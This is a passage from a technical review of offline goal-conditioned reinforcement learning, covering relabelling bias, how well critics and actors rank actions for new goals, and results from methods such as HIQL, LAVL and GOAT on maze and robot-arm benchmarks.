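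Another correction gives more weight to the records that relabelling makes rare. In the ditch example, a successful jump is 41 times as likely as a failed one to appear with the far bank as its goal (205 records against 5). Counting each failure 41 times brings the estimate back to 0.5. But the five failures then carry half the total weight, so one or two more or fewer by chance would change the estimate considerably.

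Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) use weights of this general kind in *USHER*. They show that their estimate becomes unbiased as data grows, and report that the method works on several simulated robots with random dynamics and does not lose performance in deterministic environments. However, correcting the critic does not fully correct an offline actor, because the actor also learns from relabelled successes through its cloning term.

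### Why imitating past successes can make an agent worse

Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning has no critic to correct for luck. By Bayes' rule, the policy it learns is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the data take action a in state s, averaged over all the goals the agent was pursuing. Here p(g | s, a) is the chance that the relabelling rule selects g after that action, and p(g | s) is the same chance averaged over actions. An action can therefore get a high probability because it often leads to the goal or simply because it is common.

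Suppose a robot makes 10 attempts to reach the far bank, and always takes the bridge and succeeds. In 90 attempts at other goals it jumps, and 45 of the jumps land on the far bank. Relabelling each attempt with its final state as the goal gives 55 successes for the far bank, of which 45 are jumps. When the goal is the far bank, an actor that imitates these 55 attempts jumps 82% of the time and gets across in only 59% of attempts, compared with 100% for the original robot.

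*Imitating Past Successes Can Be Very Suboptimal*, by Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), proves that relabelled imitation does not always improve the policy, and proposes a modified version that does so under certain assumptions.

AWR can correct the actor's choice in the ditch example if its critic is accurate. With α = 10, the difference of 0.4 between the two values makes each bridge record count 55 times as much as a jump record, and the actor takes the bridge 92% of the time. But if the critic learns from the same relabelled records, which contain no failed jumps, it gives jumping a value of 1. AWR then favours the jumps even more than plain imitation does, and the actor takes the bridge only 8% of the time. The actor and critic now agree on the wrong action, so neither the disagreement rate nor the value gap would reveal the mistake.

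Relabelled imitation also does badly in most of OGBench's deterministic tasks, where luck cannot be the cause. It succeeds 24% of the time in the large ant maze, against 83% for CRL, and 2% on the smallest button puzzle, against 95% for GCIQL. A critic doesn't always help, though. In the medium ant maze with stitch data, relabelled imitation reaches 45%, about the same as GCIVL and well above GCIQL's 29%.

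Relabelling adds new goals but no new actions, so even a method with a critic needs varied data. When Park and colleagues removed the random noise from the recorded actions in the simplest block-moving task, success fell from 99% to 6%.

Another remedy is to discard misleading records before training. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a filter that compares how probable a stretch of trajectory was under the goal the agent was pursuing with how probable it would have been under the goal it reached. If the ratio of these probabilities differs from 1 by more than ε, the filter drops the record. In the ditch example, it would drop all 45 lucky jumps, because the robot never jumps when its goal is the far bank.

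With this filter, the researchers prove that one round of contrastive RL lowers the return for any goal by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), assuming a finite set of states and an ideal critic. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, but returns in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so they could never drop by more than 1 anyway. The filter could hurt performance in their experiments, so they left it out of their main results.

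## How well does the critic rank actions for a new goal?

In small grid worlds, a critic that learns from exact values can rank actions well for goals it never trained on. In larger mazes and robot tasks, critics often rank them badly. They assign high values to states separated from the goal by a wall, have false peaks in their values, or make errors larger than the differences in value between actions. Few studies compare the critic's ranking with the true one. Most plot the critic's values or measure the agent's success rate, which also depends on the actor.

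### Right order, wrong values

A critic can have large errors and still rank actions correctly. In the five-cell corridor with cell 5 as the goal, a step right from cell 3 is worth −1.00 and a step left is worth −2.71. The table compares two imperfect critics.

| | Q for right | Q for left | Mean squared error | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −1.00 | −2.71 | 0 | right |
| Critic A | −3.00 | −4.71 | 4.00 | right |
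| Critic B | −1.90 | −1.80 | 0.82 | left |

Critic B has about a fifth of critic A's error, but an agent that follows critic B goes the wrong way. A study that reports only value errors on new goals therefore doesn't show how an agent would act.

The factored network of Schaul and colleagues computes each value as the dot product of a state vector and a goal vector. If the vector for a new goal has the right direction but half the right length, every value for that goal halves and their order stays the same. An error in the vector's direction can change the order.

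Schaul and colleagues measured value error and policy quality separately. Policy quality is the true return of a policy that takes higher-valued actions more often, averaged over all starting states. They scaled it so that optimal behaviour scores 1 and random behaviour 0. The score depends on how much the values differ as well as on how they rank the actions, because both affect the policy's probabilities.

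In a grid of four rooms, policy quality reached the optimal level with short vectors, while the value error kept falling as the vectors got longer. With three numbers per vector, the first seemed to separate corners from the inside of a room and the other two together to identify the room. In another test, policy quality declined gradually as the researchers hid more of the state-goal pairs from the factorisation, up to 80%. This supports generalisation to new pairings of states and goals, but not yet to goals that never appear in training.

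### Goals held out of training

Schaul and colleagues tested new goals in Lava World, a grid with deadly lava blocks. Their networks took a picture of the current room and a picture of the goal, and turned each into a vector of seven numbers. They trained on a random half of the possible goals and report useful policy quality on the other half. The training goals were spread across the whole room, so most new goals were close to one of them.

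A harder test used the four-room grid, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. The greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, could reach goals in the fourth room. The networks had already processed states from that room, though never as goals, and their shared early layers could apply features learned from those states to the new goals. The published illustration shows three test goals.

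All these experiments supplied the true values for the training pairs, so they test whether the network can generalise from correct targets. A critic that learns from rewards must generalise despite errors in its own targets. Andrychowicz and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that a greedy policy can also generalise when the critic learns from rewards, but they refer to unseen state-action pairs rather than unseen goals.

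*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) repeated the fourth-room test with a two-level critic. The upper level ranks options, which are skills that last several steps, and the lower level ranks single actions within an option. After training on 25 goals in three rooms, the agent reached three goals in the fourth room in about the optimal number of steps, though the number varied more between episodes than it did for training goals. A plain UVFA did much worse, but it also did badly on training goals, so the comparison doesn't show that it generalises worse.

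The grid worlds have only a few actions. With continuous actions, an actor trained on the critic follows the slope of its values, so the slope must also be right for new goals. Bechtle, Righetti and Meier (2022) plotted these slopes for a point mass moving to a goal in *Model Based Meta Learning of Critics for Policy Gradients*. On new goals, an ordinary learned Q-function matched the true slopes less well than a critic they trained for the purpose.

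One method updates a policy using the critic's gradient, uses a model of the robot to check how well the updated policy reaches the goal, and then adjusts the critic to improve that result. This trains the critic to improve policies rather than to predict returns. Training the critic requires a differentiable model of the robot, but using the critic to train a policy for a new goal does not.

### Values that leak through walls

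A critic can rank actions wrongly if its values depend on straight-line distance. Suppose a corridor folds back on itself. Cells 1 to 5 run left to right, and cells 6 to 10 run right to left directly below them. A wall separates the two rows except between cells 5 and 6. The goal is cell 10, directly below cell 1. The table shows what happens if the critic's value is minus the straight-line distance to the goal.

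| Cell | Steps to goal | Straight-line distance | Correct next cell | Critic's preferred next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 (stay) |
| 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 7 | 7 |

The critic's preferred action is wrong everywhere in the upper row and right everywhere in the lower row.

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found similar errors in trained critics, which they call overgeneralisation. In OGBench's large ant maze with stitch data, GCIVL gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line but far away by any route through the maze. Two points on either side of a wall have nearly the same coordinates, and an ordinary neural network tends to give similar inputs similar values. QRL's critic did not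 show this error.

GCIVL and QRL differ in both their training objective and their network. GCIVL uses an ordinary network, while QRL uses an interval quasimetric embedding (IQE), whose distances always obey the triangle inequality. Kang and colleagues swapped the two networks.

| Training objective | Ordinary network | IQE network |
|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | Values leak through walls | Much less leakage |
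| QRL | Training fails | No visible leakage |

They conclude that QRL's advantage comes from its network, not its objective. The GCIVL results support this, but QRL's failure with an ordinary network is weaker evidence. QRL's objective increases the distances between states and goals, and only the triangle inequality keeps distances longer than one recorded step from growing without limit. An ordinary network doesn't satisfy that inequality, so the objective may still help a network that does.

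The plots show values rather than rankings. If a leak raised all the values in a corridor equally, the order of the actions would not change. Success rates give indirect evidence that the order does suffer. Kang and colleagues designed another network, the Latent Alignment Network (LAN), which computes

V(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖

where φ and ψ are two separate networks that turn the state and the goal into vectors. The value is minus the distance between these vectors. The table gives GCIVL's success rates in percent when only the critic's network changes.

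| Task | Ordinary network | LAN |
|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | 72 | 88 |
| Large ant maze | 16 | 52 |
| Giant ant maze | 0 | 1 |
| Cube | 53 | 68 |
| Scene | 42 | 64 |

The improvement on Cube and Scene suggests that better generalisation also matters outside mazes. But in the giant maze, a better network alone was not enough.

CRL's critic also leaked when it combined its state and goal vectors with a dot product, as Schaul and colleagues' factored network does. When it used the distance between the vectors instead, the leaks largely disappeared, but small ripples remained throughout the maze. Such ripples can reverse the ranking of two neighbouring states even when the overall pattern of values is right.

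### False peaks

In the folded corridor, cell 1 has a higher value than cell 2, its only neighbour. An agent that follows the critic goes to cell 1 and stays there, nine steps from the goal. The actor takes the action the critic rates highest, so the disagreement rate and the value gap are both zero even though the agent never reaches the goal. In the TD3 critics that Jain and colleagues studied, by contrast, the actor settled on a local peak and missed a better action available in the same state.

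*Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) calls such a state a T-local optimum. Its value is higher than that of every other state the agent can reach in one step, but not the highest overall. Its depth is the largest number of steps within which the agent can't reach a higher value. Cell 1 has a depth of 8, because cell 9 only equals it in value and the goal is nine steps away.

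An optimal critic has no false peaks, meaning peaks in value away from the goal. With a reward of 1 on arrival, a state's value is at most γ times the value of the best state that can follow it. If the goal is reachable, some next state therefore has a higher value, so a false peak is always an error in the critic.

Bagatella and Martius trained 30 critics for each of four tasks and looked for false peaks along the agents' paths. They could not check every next state, so they sampled actions and predicted the results with a learned model. Successful episodes generally contained fewer estimated false peaks than failed ones. The difference was clearest in a large maze and faded in a pushing task that needs little planning.

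These estimates are noisy, so the researchers also counted how often the critic's value had not risen after a fixed number of steps. The counts showed the same pattern more clearly. But the value can also fail to rise because the agent searches badly for actions, so the counts don't separate the critic's errors from errors in choosing actions.

### Is the critic or the actor at fault?

Bagatella and Martius argue that errors in the critic explain why their actors often fail. They prove that if outcomes are deterministic, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under an optimal critic reaches every reachable goal. So if training made their actors follow their critics, the failures imply that the critics were wrong.

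The argument depends on that assumption, which fails if an actor settles on a local maximum of the critic's value over actions or lags behind a changing critic. The researchers state the assumption but don't test it directly.

One experiment compares the actor with a planner that uses the same critic. The planner uses a learned model to predict the results of many action sequences of 10 or 15 steps. It picks the sequence that ends in the state with the highest value, executes the first action and plans again. The tasks were steering a point through a maze, pressing buttons in a set order, pushing an object with a robot arm, and operating objects in a kitchen. For each task, an exploring agent collected 200,000 transitions (about two hours of robot time) without a goal, and the critic learned from these. The table gives average success rates in percent with critics trained by TD3.

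| How the agent chooses actions | Maze | Buttons | Pushing | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 14 | 27 | 8 | 11 |
| Planner with the critic | 30 | 23 | 69 | 38 |
| Planner with graph-corrected values | 71 | 41 | 65 | 37 |
| Planner without a critic | 3 | 10 | 73 | 43 |

The planner without a critic scores a sequence only by whether it comes close enough to the goal.

The planner's advantage over the actor doesn't show whether the errors came from the actor or the critic. The planner looks further ahead, which can get it past a false peak in the critic's values, but it also searches more thoroughly over actions, which would help if the actor had missed the critic's best action. Testing a planner that looks only one step ahead would separate these explanations. It would maximise the same value as the actor, so any improvement would come from correcting the actor's errors rather than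 from looking further ahead.

In the pushing and kitchen tasks, the planner did slightly better without a critic than with one, so its success there shows that the model was accurate, not that the critic ranked actions well. The maze gives stronger evidence of critic error, because correcting the critic's values raised success from 30% to 71% with the same planner. The critic's original ranking was still useful in the maze, since the planner almost always failed without it.

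### How planning and graphs get past a false peak

From cell 1 of the folded corridor, a planner that looks up to eight steps ahead finds nothing better than staying, but with nine steps it finds the goal. Bagatella and Martius prove the general rule under strong assumptions, including an exact model and a perfect search. A planner stays at a false peak if its horizon is no greater than the peak's depth. If the horizon exceeds the depth of every peak, and the agent executes each plan in full, it always reaches a state with a higher value.

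The model's errors can accumulate more over longer plans, and a planner may choose a sequence of actions that works only in the model. The researchers therefore kept plans to 10 or 15 steps when the agent had a goal, although exploration worked better with 30.

For deeper peaks, the method estimates long distances by combining short ones. It samples up to 1,000 recorded states and links them in a graph, using the critic's value for each pair. It removes as many of the lowest-value links, which represent the longest distances, as it can without disconnecting the agent from the goal. It then multiplies the values along the shortest path. For example, with γ = 0.99, three links of ten steps each have a value of 0.904, and their product is 0.740, the correct value for a goal 30 steps away.

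This works only if the short estimates are accurate. In the folded corridor, the critic gives the link from cell 1 to cell 10 the value of a single step. The graph would keep this link because it looks short, and the agent would remain stuck. Bagatella and Martius acknowledge that the graph can reproduce the critic's errors, especially when the data is sparse. They also found that success on the long tasks fell sharply when they sampled states for the graph uniformly from the data instead of favouring rarely visited places.

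The corrections are also slow. The actor can choose more than 100 actions per second, the planner about three, and the planner with the graph about one every three seconds. The researchers tried to correct the critic itself by penalising high values at false peaks, which would have avoided this slowdown. This failed because the results depended heavily on the settings and the values often became too low.

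### Noise on distant goals

Even without leaks or deep false peaks, random errors can reverse the critic's ranking of actions when the goal is far away. Park, Ghosh and colleagues proposed hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) in 2023 partly to address this problem. HIQL trains its critic in the same way as GCIVL but uses two actors. The upper actor picks a subgoal some steps ahead, and the lower actor picks actions to reach it.

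Suppose a goal is 100 steps away, and a critic estimates distances to it with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 5% of the true distance. A correct step leaves 99 steps and a wrong one leaves 101. The true difference is therefore 2 steps, but the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 7. Subgoals ten steps away make the comparisons much easier.

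| Comparison | Distances compared | True difference | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions for the final goal | 99 and 101 | 2 | 7.1 | 39% |
| Subgoals for the final goal | 90 and 110 | 20 | 7.1 | 0.2% |
| Actions for the subgoal | 9 and 11 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2% |

Both actors use the same critic, but the upper actor compares states that are far apart and the lower actor compares states close to its subgoal. The example exaggerates the benefit, because a network's errors for neighbouring states tend to be similar, so they partly cancel in a comparison.

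HIQL trains both actors with AWR. The upper actor's advantage is V(s₊ₖ, g) − V(s, g), where s₊ₖ is the state k steps ahead and g is the goal. The lower actor's advantage is V(s′, s₊ₖ) − V(s, s₊ₖ), where s′ is the next state and s₊ₖ replaces g as the goal.

Subgoals don't help if the critic's values are wrong over long distances. To address this, Ahn, Choi and colleagues proposed an option-aware method (OTA) in 2025 that trains a separate critic for the upper actor. OTA treats several steps as one option, which shortens the effective distance to the goal. If an option lasts 20 steps, a goal 1,000 steps away is 50 options away, so information about reaching it passes through fewer updates.

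Kang and colleagues' method, LAVL, combines HIQL's two actors with a LAN critic. On some tasks it also penalises sharp changes in value between neighbouring states. The table shows the success rates, in percent, that Kang and colleagues report for the four methods.

| Task | GCIVL | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant ant maze, navigate data | 0 | 65 | 77 | 85 |
| Giant ant maze, stitch data | 0 | 2 | 37 | 82 |
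| Giant humanoid maze, navigate data | 0 | 12 | 92 | 83 |
| Cube | 53 | 15 | 9 | 83 |
| Scene | 42 | 38 | 30 | 88 |

In the giant ant maze with navigate data, GCIVL never succeeds and HIQL succeeds 65% of the time. GCIVL's critic may therefore contain useful information about distant goals that can't be seen in one-step differences in its values. With stitch data, HIQL nearly always fails too. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues replaced only HIQL's upper critic with their own, and success on two mazes rose from nearly 0% to over 80%. This is good evidence that HIQL's critic had been ranking subgoals badly.

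HIQL and OTA do worse than GCIVL on the arm tasks, so subgoals can also hurt performance. One possible reason is that the learned subgoal encoding omits details that the lower actor needs.

Kang and colleagues also measured how well critics order states along an expert's path to the goal. Their score is the share of state pairs in which the critic gives the later state the higher value, so random ordering scores 0.5. Distant goals require a discount factor close to 1. As Kang and colleagues raised it towards 1, ordinary networks' scores fell, in some cases almost to 0.5, while LAN's stayed high.

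The score doesn't measure the ranking of actions directly, because it never compares a state on the path with one just off it. A critic could order all the states on the path correctly and still give the highest value to a dead end beside it. But a low score indicates a problem, as with the straight-line critic in the folded corridor, which scores 0.56.

### Quasimetric and bilinear critics

The triangle inequality gives a quasimetric critic some information about new pairs of states and goals. In the earlier maze example, if the critic has learned that the distance from W to the junction X is one step and the distance from X to N is one step, its estimate of the distance from W to N can't exceed two steps, even if training never paired W with N.

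Obeying the triangle inequality doesn't guarantee the right ranking. The inequality limits how far away N can appear, but a leak makes a goal appear too close. It also limits ripples, since two states one step apart in both directions can differ by at most one step in their distance to any goal. But a wrong step can still rank above a correct one within that limit. In Kang and colleagues' plots, LAN also avoided leaks, although its distances don't have to obey the inequality, so the inequality isn't necessary for good generalisation in their mazes.

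Bilinear critics compute φ(s)ᵀWψ(g), where W is a learned matrix. Without W, this is the dot product that Schaul and colleagues used. Adding W hardly changes what the critic can represent, because the state or goal network could learn the same transformation. Kang and colleagues tried both forms in LAVL, along with two quasimetric networks, IQE and the metric residual network (MRN). The table gives success rates in percent on giant mazes with stitch data, which test new pairings over long distances. For LAN, IQE and MRN, it shows the best result from three strengths of the penalty on sharp changes.

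| Task | LAN | IQE | MRN | Dot product | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 91 | 45 | 29 | 67 | 73 |
| Ant maze | 78 | 78 | 73 | 75 | 77 |
| Humanoid maze | 80 | 80 | 75 | 0 | 5 |
| Cube | 79 | 34 | 35 | 64 | 66 |
| Scene | 87 | 26 | 31 | 26 | 31 |

All five networks did well in the ant maze. The quasimetric critics also handled the humanoid maze, where the bilinear critics almost always failed. The bilinear critics did better in the point maze and on Cube. Kang and colleagues suggest that a strict quasimetric structure can hinder training. The optimal values satisfy the triangle inequality, but the critic's estimates during training need not.

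These success rates don't isolate the critic's ranking. LAVL's actors receive the subgoal as encoded by part of the critic's network, so changing the critic also changes the actors' input. GCIVL has no subgoals, so it avoids this problem. Using IQE instead of an ordinary network in GCIVL improved success in mazes but tended to lower it on arm tasks, so the mixed results for quasimetric critics don't depend on the shared encoding.

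## How well does the actor choose actions for a new goal?

Actors usually succeed less often on new goals than on familiar ones, and the size of the drop depends heavily on how they were trained. The drop is largest for actors that clone every recorded action. It is smaller for actors that mainly copy the actions their critic rates highly, even though the critic isn't used after training. Most of the evidence compares whole algorithms, so it doesn't show whether an actor handles a new goal better or worse than its own critic.

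### Training goals on half a circle

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a simple test in which an agent moves a point around a plane by up to 1 unit along each axis per step. The plane has no walls, so the best policy moves towards the goal on both axes as fast as the limit allows. The training goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lie all around that circle and a larger one of radius 20. An agent that had learned to reach only the upper half would score about 50% on the smaller circle.

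The researchers compared five kinds of agent:

- Cloning copies the recorded action for the goal the agent was pursuing at the time.
- Relabelled cloning copies it for goals reached later in the same trajectory.
- Weighted cloning, a method known as WGCSL, adds weights like those in AWR and almost ignores actions whose advantage falls below a threshold.
- DDPG with hindsight relabelling has no cloning term.
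- Pessimistic Q-learning (CQL) trains the actor in the same way as DDPG, but its critic's loss pushes down the values of actions that are not in the data.

Each agent learned from 10 clean expert trajectories, 10 noisy ones or 50 noisy ones. The table gives success rates in percent for the small circle, then the large one.

| Method | 10 clean | 10 noisy | 50 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67 / 45 | 29 / 6 | 57 / 10 |
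| Relabelled cloning | 72 / 3 | 66 / 12 | 98 / 33 |
| Weighted cloning | 82 / 40 | 94 / 53 | 96 / 81 |
| DDPG with relabelling | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 16 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 39 / 1 | 52 / 16 | 84 / 75 |

Weighted cloning did well with all three datasets. Plain cloning handled new goals when the data was clean but copied the noise in noisy data. With ten trajectories, DDPG's actor missed even the familiar goals, so its score of 0 is not evidence about generalisation. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to a critic that overestimates the value of actions missing from the data. If they are right, the actor failed because it followed an inaccurate critic.

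With the clean data, CQL's paths stayed in the upper half of the plane. The researchers tried five strengths of pessimism, from 0.01 to 5, but none raised success on the large circle above 9%. With 50 noisy trajectories, CQL reached 75%, slightly below weighted cloning. Its difficulty with new goals therefore depends on how much of the plane the data covers.

### Moving objects outside the training region

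The same study includes a larger benchmark with simulated robot arms and a robot hand. In most of its nine task groups, the data covers only one region, such as the right side of a table. Each group has one task inside that region and one or three outside it, which makes 9 familiar tasks and 17 new ones. The researchers did not restrict the data for the hand, though, so its distant goals may not be entirely new.

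Four of the 17 new tasks combine a familiar goal with an unfamiliar starting position, so they test new states rather than new goals. Weighted cloning succeeds at pushing an object across the table 93% of the time when the start and goal are both on the familiar side, 63% when only the goal is new, 68% when only the start is new, and 48% when both are new.

The next table gives success rates averaged over all tasks, from 200 random goals per task and five training runs. The last column is the rate on new tasks divided by the rate on familiar ones.

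| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |
| Relabelled cloning | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Weighted cloning | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| DDPG with relabelling | 44.6% | 23.7% | 53% |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |

CQL does worse than weighted cloning on new goals, but it keeps almost the same share of its success as weighted cloning does when the goals are new. These averages therefore give little support to Yang and colleagues' suggestion that CQL does worse because pessimism restrains generalisation. Much of its deficit comes from tasks that it also fails on familiar goals. It slides a puck to a familiar target only 20% of the time in one group, and it almost never succeeds with the hand.

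The comparison is fairer on tasks where both methods handle the familiar goals well. When an arm must lift an object higher than it did in training, CQL falls from 100% to 45% and weighted cloning from 99% to 67%. When the arm must carry an object to the unfamiliar side of the table, CQL falls only from 92% to 82%, and weighted cloning from 94% to 89%. Pessimism may therefore do substantial harm in the lifting task but little in the carrying task.

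### A bound on the loss for new goals

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why weighted cloning should generalise. It compares the actor with an expert that acts well for every goal. Since the data contains no such expert, the actor imitates a surrogate, which is the recorded behaviour after the critic's weights have made good actions more common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return that the actor loses relative to the true expert, averaged over test pairs of start and goal, is at most

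2R/(1 − γ)² × [imitation error + expert gap + distribution shift + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m)]

where R is the largest possible reward. The terms in the brackets have different remedies:

- The imitation error measures how far the actor's action probabilities differ from the surrogate's on the training data. Training the actor reduces it.
- The expert gap measures how far the surrogate differs from the true expert. The critic matters here, because more accurate advantages give a better surrogate.
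- The distribution shift measures how far the test pairs differ from the training pairs. It is 0 if both come from the same distribution and 2 if they don't overlap at all.
- The square root shrinks as the number of training examples m grows, and it is larger when the actor can represent more policies (|Π| is their number). The researchers count relabelling as a way to increase m, although several copies of one transition are not independent examples.

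The bound is too loose to be useful when every test goal lies outside the training region. The experiments use γ = 0.98 and rewards of at most 1, so the factor in front of the brackets is 2/0.02² = 5,000. The shift is 2 for such goals, which makes the bound at least 10,000, but no policy can lose more than 50, the largest possible return. The shift is also the same whether the goals are just outside the region or far beyond it. The theorem therefore can't explain why a network's actions carry over to goals outside its data, though it can motivate a training method.

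### How the critic's weights help on new goals

The researchers used the theorem to design GOAT, a form of weighted cloning that multiplies three weights for each recorded action. The first is the exponential of the advantage, as in AWR. The second is 1 for actions above an advantage threshold and 0.05 for the rest. In most tasks, the threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of actions exceed it. The third weight lies between 0.5 and 1 and is larger when the values from five separately trained critics vary more.

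This third weight is a proxy for how rare a pair of state and goal is. A second theorem shows that training evenly on all such pairs minimises the largest possible distribution shift, and the critics' values tend to vary more for rare pairs. But reweighting can't supply pairs that the data lacks. In a sample of 10,000 relabelled records, the weight was larger for distant goals and for records on which the actor's error was large.

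GOAT, which adds several parts to plain cloning, succeeds on 67.9% of attempts at the new tasks. Adding advantage weights to relabelled cloning raised success from 62% to 89% on familiar tasks and from 29% to 53% on new ones, a similar gain on both. Adding the threshold then raised success on new tasks to 62% but did not improve it on familiar ones. Yang and colleagues explain that the threshold removes inferior ways of reaching a goal, which the actor might otherwise blend with better ones.

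In all these agents, the critic only sets how strongly the actor copies actions recorded for training goals, and never rates an action for a new goal. It can still affect the actor's choices for new goals, because the actor's network applies what it learned from the better actions to new goals too.

The type of critic also matters more for new goals than for familiar ones. When the researchers replaced GOAT's action values with state values, success on familiar tasks fell only from 90% to 88%, but success on new tasks fell from 68% to 51%. In the lifting task, success at unfamiliar heights fell from 72% to 18%.

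The choice of goals in the actor's training has a smaller effect. Giving nearby relabelled goals more weight reduced success on new tasks from 62.1% to 59.5% and left familiar tasks almost unchanged. Lowering the critic's value estimates can also help. Training GOAT's critics with a loss that penalises overestimates more than underestimates raised success on new tasks to 70.9%. CQL's penalty also lowers value estimates, but adding it to weighted cloning did not help, so the benefit depends on how the critic lowers its estimates.

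These experiments compare algorithms rather than an actor with its own critic. The gap between weighted cloning and DDPG on new tasks (62.1% versus 23.7%) cannot be attributed to the actor alone. The two methods train their critics with similar losses, but both losses use the actor's next action in the target, so the critics differ too. Separating the effects of the two networks would require fixing the critic and testing whether its preferred action for each new goal works better than the actor's.

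Yang and colleagues trained agents on one side of the table, then let them continue learning on both sides with DDPG and relabelling. Most learned faster than an agent that started from scratch, but the agent from relabelled cloning, which had a trained actor but no trained critic, had almost no head start. The researchers infer that trained critics probably contain information useful for the new goals. Another explanation is that the untrained critic could have spoiled a good actor, because DDPG trains the actor on the critic's values. The agents from CQL and from MARWIL, a form of weighted cloning without the advantage threshold, also improved slowly, even though they had trained critics.

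### Familiar states and goals in new pairings

A new pairing of state and goal requires an actor to use both inputs together. In the maze example, one trajectory runs from W through the junction X to E, and another runs from S through X to N. No recorded trajectory goes from W to N, and recording more trajectories of the same two kinds would not add one. Even so, a policy that ignores the goal and copies how often each action occurs in each state would go north at X half the time, so it would reach N in half of its attempts from W.

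*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* uses this idea to define combinatorial generalisation. It compares an actor's success on the state-goal pairs that such a blended policy would visit with its success on pairs from within single trajectories. An actor that clones relabelled trajectories trains only on pairs from within single trajectories, so even unlimited data doesn't guarantee that it will succeed on the others.

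The paper includes a small experiment with the same structure as the W-to-N problem. The researchers trained ten copies of a decision transformer, a cloned policy that also receives recent states and actions. Three copies reached the goal. In the starting state, they ignored the goal and took the only action the data contained for that state. The seven that failed ignored the state and took the action that usually accompanied that goal in the data.

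The researchers then changed the data so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal, and all ten copies failed. In a second problem, the same kind of change made all ten copies go from succeeding to failing. The earlier successes had come from a shortcut that happened to work on the test.

The main experiments use mazes in which each data-collecting policy stays in its own region and the regions overlap only slightly. Within a region the agent moves in varied directions, so its position alone isn't enough to determine the right action. Both the decision transformer and a simpler policy trained by behavioral cloning struggled to get from a start in one region to a goal in another.

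The researchers improved these policies without adding a critic. In the W-to-N example, their method works as follows:

1. Take the recorded step east from W, with X as its goal.
2. Find a state close to X on another trajectory, here the one from S to N.
3. Replace the goal with a later state on that trajectory, such as N.

The actor now has an example of stepping east from W with N as its goal. This action is right for N, but it could have been wrong for a completely random goal. The method replaced the goal this way in half of the training examples. It improved both policies in five of six mazes. In four tasks with image inputs, it improved the simpler policy every time and the transformer in three.

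The replacement relies on a measure of distance between states, and the researchers used straight-line distance. If this measure groups two states on opposite sides of a wall, the actor can learn from the new goal to walk into the wall. A similar error occurs when a critic overestimates the value of states that are separated from the goal by a wall.

Park and colleagues point out that new pairings of states and goals are useful even when every recorded trajectory is optimal. For example, an agent could move two objects in one episode after seeing recordings of only one object moving. Cloning doesn't always fail on such pairings, and it did better than GCIQL in OGBench's medium ant maze with stitch data. The short trajectories in that data can overlap anywhere in the maze, which may make them easier to combine than trajectories from regions that barely touch.

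An agent without an actor can also fail on new pairings. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* tests agents that pick up and move boxes on a grid. They sample actions using the critic's values, with higher-valued actions more likely. In training, the agents move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, and in the test they must move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter.

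A deep Q-network, whose targets contain its own value estimates, was nearly perfect with one box but scored 0% with four. CRL and a related method, which learn from the states that actually followed, did much worse on the test than in training, even with one box. With several boxes, the agent sometimes carried one to the far quarter too early and created an arrangement it had never seen in training, so the test mixed new pairings with new states.

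A second test avoided this problem. During training, some boxes were already on their targets, but at test time the agent had to place them all. CRL still did well if training had required it to move three of the four boxes. Critics can therefore handle some new pairings without learning from their own estimates, if the states along the way are familiar.

### Goals farther away than any in training

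*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that learn to be optimal for goals within some distance and remain optimal for more distant goals. It derives this ability from planning invariance, meaning that the policy takes the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable waypoint.

Suppose an actor in a long corridor has learned to reach goals up to 5 cells away, and its new goal is 40 cells to the right. A planner would suggest a waypoint 5 cells to the right, and the actor would go right to reach it. If the actor is planning invariant, it also goes right when given the distant goal. The same argument applies after every step until the goal is within 5 cells.

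The paper proves that a policy defined by a quasimetric is planning invariant if the planner uses the same quasimetric. This result supports using a quasimetric critic to choose actions directly, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a separate actor. An ordinary actor network trained on nearby goals may not choose the action that ranks best under the quasimetric for a distant goal. Planning invariance also doesn't require a good planner, so a planning-invariant policy can keep walking into a wall if the waypoints lead there.

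An actor can reach far fewer goals when they are farther away, as Yang and colleagues' test with two circles of goals shows. After training on 50 noisy trajectories, relabelled cloning reached 98% of goals on the small circle, so it had learned to move in every direction. It reached only 33% on the large circle, although the best first action is almost always the same for two goals in the same direction. Weighted cloning fell only from 96% to 81%. Distance may not explain the whole drop, because the outer part of the plane may also have been poorly covered by the training data.

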